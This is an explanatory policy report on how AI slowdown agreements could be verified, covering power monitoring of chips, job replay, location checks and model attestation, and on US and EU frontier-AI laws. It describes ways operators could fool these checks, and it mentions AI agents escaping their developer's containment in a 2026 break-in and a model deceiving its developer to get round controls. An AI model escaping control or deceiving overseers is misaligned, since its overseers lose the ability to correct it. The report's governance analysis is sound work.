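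Both plans rely on software or circuits inside a chip that the company controls. A verifier can avoid this by measuring the chip's electricity use from outside, without reading any data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggested that power draw might be enough to distinguish developing AI from using it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, ran them or sat idle.

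Earlier studies built their detectors using examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that two such detectors reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but one caught only 43 percent of the training when the operator used a disguise that was not in its examples. Kimpson instead built a detector using only examples of permitted work and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, short bursts of training alternated with ordinary inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

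These results are very good, but they depend on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the detector will raise constant false alarms, which the verifier will soon notice. But if the company trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later fail to flag it. The verifier can check for this by running known training and seeing whether the detector flags it, though this does not expose every kind of corrupted recording.

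Monitoring a data centre is also very different from monitoring one chip. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and frontier models are probably thousands of times larger. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very few for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A verifier would have to combine the readings and look for training on many chips at once, which is what a frontier training run involves.

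### Repeating a random sample of the work

A verifier can also check a company's account of what its chips did. The company might declare that a particular model answered a given prompt at a given time. The verifier then repeats the job and checks whether the answer is the same.

The hard part is to do this without learning the company's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one, but the verifier cannot work backwards from the hash to the data. A full check could then go like this:

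1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy all the traffic, and the verifier keeps only the hashes and the times.
2. The company stores the full data, with a record of the job that produced it.
3. The verifier later picks some of the records at random.
4. A sealed set of computers that both sides have inspected compares the chosen records with the hashes and runs the jobs again.
5. The sealed computers report whether the results match, and then erase their memory.

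Because the verifier already has the hashes, the company can't rewrite a record once it knows which ones the verifier has picked.

Suppose 1 percent of a company's records are false. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the false records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. That gives the verifier about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and this chance is almost the same whether the company has a million records or a billion. If the company falsifies only 0.1 percent of its records, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding a false one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. Each record should also represent roughly the same amount of computing, because otherwise a single false record could hide a large training run.

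Repeating a job can give a slightly different result, because AI chips may add up numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which leaves a little room for cheating.

Even if every declared job is genuine, the company may have run undeclared ones. The record of traffic can help reveal these, because a secretly trained model is of no use until it leaves the data centre or responds to queries from outside, and either would create traffic that the declared jobs don't account for. The verifier can also compare the total computing in the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in that time, and any large gap would need an explanation.

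Verifying that chips only run existing models would not rule out their use for AI research. Automated AI research is largely inference, and companies also use inference to produce examples for training later models. According to Amodo, a slowdown agreement might require a company to show, more specifically, that the model it uses for internal AI research has passed certain evaluations. To check this, a verifier would need to know which model was running, and electricity readings alone would probably not show that.

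### Whether chips are where their owner says

A company could obey every rule in its declared data centres while moving some of its chips to a secret one. Location checks are meant to prevent this. They have progressed faster than other kinds of verification because the US government also wants to use them to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China.

The main method relies on the speed of light. A *landmark server*, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows that this particular chip replied. The owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is random.

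If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

away. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit holds however the signal travelled, but the 1,000 km limit holds only if it went through ordinary fibre all the way.

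The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. If these delays took up 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 800 km away through fibre. But the verifier can't safely subtract these delays, since a dishonest owner might have faster equipment than an honest one. An owner who deliberately slows the signal only makes the chip look further away, which weakens their own proof.

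The method is therefore better at ruling out a distant country than at confirming an address. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It does not show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. Several servers can narrow the area down. If two servers are 1,800 km apart and the chip answers each through fibre within 10 milliseconds, it must be in the overlap of two circles centred on the servers, an area at most 200 km wide and about 870 km long.

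*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed locating chips accurately as an unsolved problem. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) judged that governments and companies could introduce location checks based on signal delay within about a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

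Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high but think it could be evaded. A cheat might manipulate the network or take control of a landmark server. The method also works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so a verifier would not notice a chip disappearing from a lorry or a warehouse.

For this reason they recommend combining it with physical checks. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with their records, though serial number stickers are easy to forge. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled chips to China and shown inspectors replica servers with the original labels. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore test that the equipment works and confirm the identity of whoever is showing them round. Video inspections are cheaper,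 but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre, so an inspector should ask staff to do something unexpected on camera.

The US authorities could also choose chip serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. An honest owner would lose little, because data centres routinely replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

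In a slowdown, companies or their auditors could use the same methods on each other's declared chips. Location checks would make it much harder to move chips out of the buildings where other checks apply, though they do not show what a chip is doing.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A company could let auditors examine a cautious model and then give its customers, or its own researchers, a different one. A competitor or regulator would need to know that the tested and deployed systems are the same. PRIME's Russian text puts this a little loosely, describing the claim Brundage wants to prove as the tested system being deployed at scale.

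Hashes can also show that a data centre is running the same model that auditors tested. When the auditors finish their tests, they calculate a hash of the model's parameters and of the software that runs it. Later, when a chip in a data centre loads a model, a protected part of the hardware calculates the hash again and signs it with the chip's secret key, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. An auditor, a regulator or a customer can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the one from the tests, without seeing the parameters.

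If a company changes one parameter out of a trillion, the hashes no longer match, even if the change makes the model safer. Companies also serve compressed versions of their models to save computing power, and each version has its own hash. Auditors would have to test every version or agree in advance on which changes need no new test.

Models with the same parameters may not behave the same way either, because behaviour also depends on instructions, tools and filters. If the hash leaves these out, an auditor who relies on it could make the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

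The verifier also has to be able to trust the chip. An attestation is reliable only if the secret key and the hardware protecting it are secure, and the company being checked has physical access to both. Two American companies might be willing to rely on Nvidia's security features, but the Chinese government might not, so researchers are also working on methods that don't require a chip both sides trust. One option is to take a random sample of the answers customers received and regenerate them on the tested copy of the model. If a different model had produced the originals, the new answers would not match them closely enough.

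This kind of verification also has uses outside arms control. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more people and funding in the field, points out that an AI provider could use it to prove that it is running the model its customers pay for. Companies might therefore buy the technology even without an agreement to slow down.

### Maturity and cost

IFP, where Brundage is a fellow, concluded in August 2026 that no AI verification technology was mature. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on it. The methods differ a good deal in how far they have come:

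| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs from chips | Proposal | New firmware, a register of chips and regular inspections |
| Electricity monitoring | Laboratory experiments | A sensor and a recorder for each power supply |
| Repeating random jobs | Pilot on a rack of H200 chips | Trusted hardware (a modern rack can cost more than $3 million) |
| Location by signal delay | Early prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers |
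| On-site inspection | Established | Labour and travel |
| Attestation of deployed models | Basic features exist in current chips but need to be more robust | Stronger security in the chips, and new tests after updates |

As with audits, people with the right skills are in shorter supply than money, and so is the time needed to find out how each method fails when someone seriously tries to defeat it.

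### What Cold War inspectors could count

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that could be counted. Each side was allowed up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors visited bases to count the warheads on selected missiles. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors could confirm the number without learning the design. Hashes would similarly let a verifier confirm that two AI models match without seeing either.

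Governments had paid for much of the technology before they needed it. The Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect nuclear explosions from a distance through Project Vela, which IFP cites as a model for AI. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear test at the other country's site.

For verification, chips are the closest thing in AI to missiles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that limits on compute are popular partly because compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that others can find it, deny access to it and measure it. Few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

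Checking what chips are doing is unlike checking missiles, because a chip can answer customers' questions one minute and train a forbidden model the next. Finished models, unlike warheads, can also be copied, so someone could carry one out of the building on a few disks. Inspectors can count covered warheads, but counting models would be of little use because one model may be far more dangerous than a thousand others. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a limit that works today may be too loose in two years. Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison than nuclear ones, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" when they suspect another member of cheating.

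In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and failed to discover its secret weapons programme. Afterwards the agency began to consider all the information it could get about a country. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it covered only declared data centres. Baker and colleagues list several ways to find undeclared ones, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. They concede that inspectors using these methods would still struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or kept secret carefully enough.

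Even a small hidden site can be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheat might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a permitted training run on monitored chips. To catch this, inspectors would also have to review the permitted run's code and data, perhaps with automated tools that protect the company's secrets. An agreement might exempt small clusters because they cannot train a large model, but that exemption might not stay safe. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that companies are getting better at combining distant clusters for a single training run.

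### Whether a slowdown has to wait for better tools

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, summarises and rejects the argument that the technology for monitoring a slowdown is not ready. Sceptics argue that governments would accept monitoring equipment only if it protected trade secrets and other sensitive information, and that such equipment cannot yet withstand a determined state, which could physically attack the hardware or fake the work it appears to be doing. On this view, a slowdown might have to wait for years of research.

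The commentary proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI Frontiers calls this "whole-lab inspection" and argues that it needs no new inventions, since companies already collect most of the information for their own purposes. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether they were attempts to build a more capable model. They could also enforce rules that sensors on power cables could not check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision. Records from chip makers, satellite images and electricity use would help them look for hidden projects.

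This removes the hardest technical requirement, but only by giving up the secrecy that made it necessary. The commentary's response is that states can already steal AI companies' secrets quite easily, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. That is probably true of many secrets, but a company may still prefer a risk of theft to certain disclosure. Whether governments would accept such inspectors depends as much on politics as on technology.

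Inspectors would also have to read an enormous amount of material, and a dishonest company might have falsified some of it. The commentary suggests that AI agents could help, but the agents could make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that the outside investigators at OpenAI relied on.

Some people who want better verification technology think a slowdown would be possible without it, but cruder. IFP argues that without progress in verification, an agreement might have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview published on 1 December by a self-described non-expert under the name David (in Somerville), similarly concludes that an agreement to stop training today would probably mean turning data centres off and checking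 them with inspectors and satellites. It adds that verification tools would allow companies to turn them back on.

The sceptics are right that no available tool could reliably prove to a hostile government that a busy data centre was not training a model. As AI Frontiers correctly argues, governments could do without such a tool if they required companies to switch their chips off, because an idle data centre uses far less electricity and inspectors can see that it is idle. A slowdown would lose companies new products even if their chips could keep serving customers, but switching the chips off would also lose them most of their current income.

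An agreement among American companies would be easier to verify than one between the United States and China. A company that wanted to cheat would not have a state's resources, and it would have to hide the cheating from employees who could report it to a regulator or a journalist. Verification tools that would not satisfy a rival government might be good enough for a competing company, particularly alongside audits.

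### Who has paid for pilots

Brundage wrote that AI companies could speed up this technology now by funding and joining pilot projects, but that as far as he knew they had not yet done so. The public evidence mostly supports him. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in mid-August, describes the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers. A post by Amodo describes two projects that were under way that month. Amodo was building a pilot system to repeat random jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with devices on the network cables to record the traffic. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running servers with H100 chips in a research cluster so that a government-funded team could try to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's post does not name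 any AI company as a funder of either project.

Some related work did involve large companies. Nvidia, which was developing its location check, makes chips and is not a frontier AI company in the sense used here. Google DeepMind's pilot of double-blind evaluations could also produce useful technology, but it does not show what the rest of a data centre is doing.

Research has continued since Brundage's article, apparently with little help from the companies he was addressing. Kimpson, who works at the University of Melbourne and the research programme MATS, ran the November experiment on a chip hosted by Amodo. By early December, no frontier AI company appeared to have announced that it was paying for a pilot to verify how its chips are used.

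IFP has suggested several projects they could join. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with the industry, which would set up shared test hardware, offer prizes and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. In its most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test how well the methods work against skilled people who have a reason to cheat, which is the evidence the field most lacks.

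The companies could contribute hardware as well as money. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, or roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months before GPT-5.

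## Laws that reward or require caution

Brundage's fourth proposal is that AI companies promote laws that strengthen incentives for safety, security and outside scrutiny. The available text of PRIME's summary breaks off before any mention of a particular law.

Companies have less control over laws, which only a legislature can pass, than over whether to admit an auditor or fund a pilot project. But a law also binds companies that would never act voluntarily. Under a law, cautious companies lose less ground to competitors, who have to take the same precautions.

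### Six legal tools

Most of the laws and bills on frontier AI combine several of these tools:

| Tool | What a company must do | Who enforces it | Effect on the gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Publish its safety rules and test results | A regulator or attorney general | Small, but competitors and customers can see who is cutting corners |
| **Mandatory audits** | Give outsiders access and respond to their findings | A regulator who reads the auditors' reports | Raise the chance of detecting a broken promise |
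| **Incident reporting** | Tell the government about serious failures by a deadline | The office that receives the reports, or an attorney general | Makes it harder to stay ahead by hiding a failure |
| **Liability** | Pay for the harm its models cause | Courts, when victims sue | Lowers the value of winning with an unsafe model |
| **Licensing** | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | An authority that can refuse | Removes the gain from skipping precautions, but delays careful companies too |
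| **Power to block** | Stop work on a model, or withdraw it, when ordered | A government department or a court | Removes the gain from that model |

Fines deter a company only if they are large compared with what it can gain. OpenAI's products brought in a gross profit of about $110 million a week in late 2025. California's law and the main federal bill both allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about an hour and a half of that profit. The federal bill counts each day as a new violation, which raises the maximum to $7 million a week. OpenAI would still come out ahead if breaking the rules raised its gross profit by more than about 6 percent, even if the government caught every violation. Court orders to comply are a more serious threat.

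Liability has no fixed maximum, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a rushed release has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage. A company that could pay in full faces an expected cost of $200 million, so it should be willing to spend $100 million to remove the risk. If the company has only $5 billion, its expected cost falls to $50 million, and that spending no longer looks worthwhile. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance.

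Victims usually also have to prove that a company was careless. After the Hugging Face break-in, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for rules like those for keepers of wild animals, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for any harm it does, even if the cage was strong. Under a similar rule for AI, Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI's models had caused the damage.

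Licensing makes a company wait for approval, while a power to block lets it go ahead until the government intervenes. None of the laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed requires a licence to train a frontier model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law leaves out several of that bill's most controversial requirements, including a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely.

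The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings summarises as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the rules.

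A company therefore writes much of the rule it must follow, and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would not have kept Anthropic to its promise to pause, which the company dropped in February with a public explanation.

The summer's break-ins exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting duty. A company that loses control of a model must report it as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured, but nobody was hurt in the break-ins. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether its agents' behaviour met that definition.

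*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, assessed the law in November, a year after it passed. It describes the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their technology, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The approach aims to solve this problem through disclosure, which gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

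Ziosi and co-authors think the law is a critical first step but that California also needs to increase the number of people who can evaluate AI systems, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Basic choices about how to apply the law remain, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. The study offers guidance on carrying out the law but does not measure whether the law has made companies more careful. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI.

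Other reviewers were less satisfied with the law's design. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared it with ten principles for governing AI and judged it "foundational but limited", finding that it matched selected principles only partially or vaguely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should also prohibit companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A company can meet a duty to disclose by accurately describing a weak safeguard, without strengthening it.

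New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a comparable bill, SB 315.

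### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Companies with the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

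The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A large company would pay much more under the percentage than it would for an American fine. OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 was running at about $18 billion a year, so 3 percent would be about $540 million, or roughly five weeks of its gross profit at the time. Losing access to European customers could cost far more.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, according to Reuters. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. But The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such tests, which would mean that European law covers dangerous experiments less well than dangerous products. OpenAI's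 prototype is a difficult case because the company never meant to sell it, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in the same break-in.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. Its main bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape that week as the kind of incident companies should not keep secret. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supported the bill by mid-September.

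The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they do.
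- **Very large frontier developers** have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. They must hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards are good enough.

The bill would close much of the gap in California's reporting rule by counting the loss of control of a model as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The government could therefore examine an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's long before a break-in.

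The verifier would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not keep them from the government. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response. The bill does not directly require the company to make every repair the verifier recommends. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is required, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on how strict those rules were.

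The standard for "good enough" also leaves room for argument. A company would have to reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the expected benefits outweigh it. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion, so a company that expected $20 billion in benefits could say it met the standard. But the benefits of a new technology are easy to exaggerate, and the people harmed by a disaster may not be those who gain from the model.

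The bill's strongest tool is an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, and it works like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding and serves a provisional order on the company. It takes effect at once, without advance warning if the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
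3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A company that disobeyed the order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by renaming the system.

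These powers could stop a dangerous training run, but they could not control the industry's overall pace. Each order needs evidence of a present or impending danger from a particular model and applies only to the company that developed it, so competitors could carry on. The sponsors do not want a general slowdown either. Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

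### Anthropic's draft and the proposed ban

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
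| **Who can stop a model** | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **When the model has to stop** | At once, with a challenge afterwards | Only after the government persuades the court |
| **Standards for evaluators** | The Commerce Department writes and updates them | The Commerce Department may not write any |
| **State laws** | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Overrides similar laws, and stops states from suspending models on these grounds |

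Both texts set similar thresholds of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. Under Anthropic's draft, the harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

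The court would then decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest, least demanding audits. That would recreate the conflict of interest that a mandatory audit should reduce.

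Hashim also found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good rules on company security and provisions on containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic also had practical reasons to distrust government discretion, since the administration had already forced it to suspend two models and was fighting it in court over a military contract. But the FRONTIER Act offers some protection against arbitrary orders too, because it would forbid any official, including the president, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure.

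Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Even so, the draft shows what Anthropic was willing to ask Congress for in the weeks after its chief executive called for a slower pace.

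The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the only one of the three proposals that would directly require a halt across the industry. The magazine Reason argued in November that the list of traits would criminalise AI that already exists, which illustrates how hard it is to define a technology before anyone has built it. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

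### The dispute over state laws

Trahan and Obernolte's bill grew out of a draft they released in June, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). The July bill would block fewer kinds of state law but sets no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws on fraud or privacy.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes the June draft as a compromise. Obernolte accepted federal duties for AI companies, and Trahan accepted a broad override of state laws. Companies like the override because they would follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the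 draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Replacing state laws with federal rules is reasonable if the federal rules are stronger. The FRONTIER Act mostly meets that condition today, with its licensed verifiers and emergency orders. The exchange would be worse if the federal government stopped enforcing the Act, because states could no longer respond with their own laws. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue companies for many violations of the federal rules.

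State laws are vulnerable even without such a bill. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the US Justice Department joined a legal challenge to Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. State lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

### The White House and the next Congress

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June executive order set up optional reviews of companies' new frontier models. At the end of July, Transformer expected the White House to release a framework within days that would make this testing more formal, but the White House did not publish it. Several companies made further promises in a voluntary accord in September, but Congress set no penalty for breaking them.

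A company that fears the government's reaction may hold back a model even if no law requires it to. Transformer made this point when it called the June order a de facto licensing system. But under informal rules, a company cannot easily tell what would satisfy officials or whether they will treat its competitors the same way. A published law would give a careful company more certainty about both.

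Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Any bill needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they kept the United States close to or ahead of China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce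 it.

### What companies have lobbied for

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers at leading AI companies were publicly urging governments, competitors and other institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

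OpenAI's record is less consistent. In 2023 it advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a year later it opposed California's SB 1047. Its president, Greg Brockman, then helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is therefore a real change. The company risks little while the bill stays in committee, but if the bill passes, it would give the government power to stop OpenAI's training runs.

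Anthropic has more often backed binding rules. It opposed a 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, and supported SB 53. In July 2026 it helped delay a Senate bill, Transformer reports, because companies would have assessed their own risks without publishing the results. The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October partly reverses these positions. It would still require outside evaluation and disclosure, but the evaluators would certify themselves, and the bill would override SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

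Companies can also oppose a law through trade associations, without using their own names. When SB 53 was before the legislature, an analysis for the California State Assembly listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, opposed the bill unless it was amended. A company that follows Brundage's advice would need to check its trade associations' positions as well as its chief executive's statements.

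More direct lobbying continued through the summer. Within days of the July letter on pacing, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. A company can reasonably support both openness and safety rules, but the two positions can conflict because open-weight models are the hardest kind to withdraw after release.

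The best evidence of a company's sincerity is its support for a rule that would let someone else stop it, particularly when the bill has a chance of passing. A company gives up nothing by calling for regulation in general, and doing so may even help it resist a specific bill, because it can say that it supports regulation but objects to that bill.

### Objections and replies

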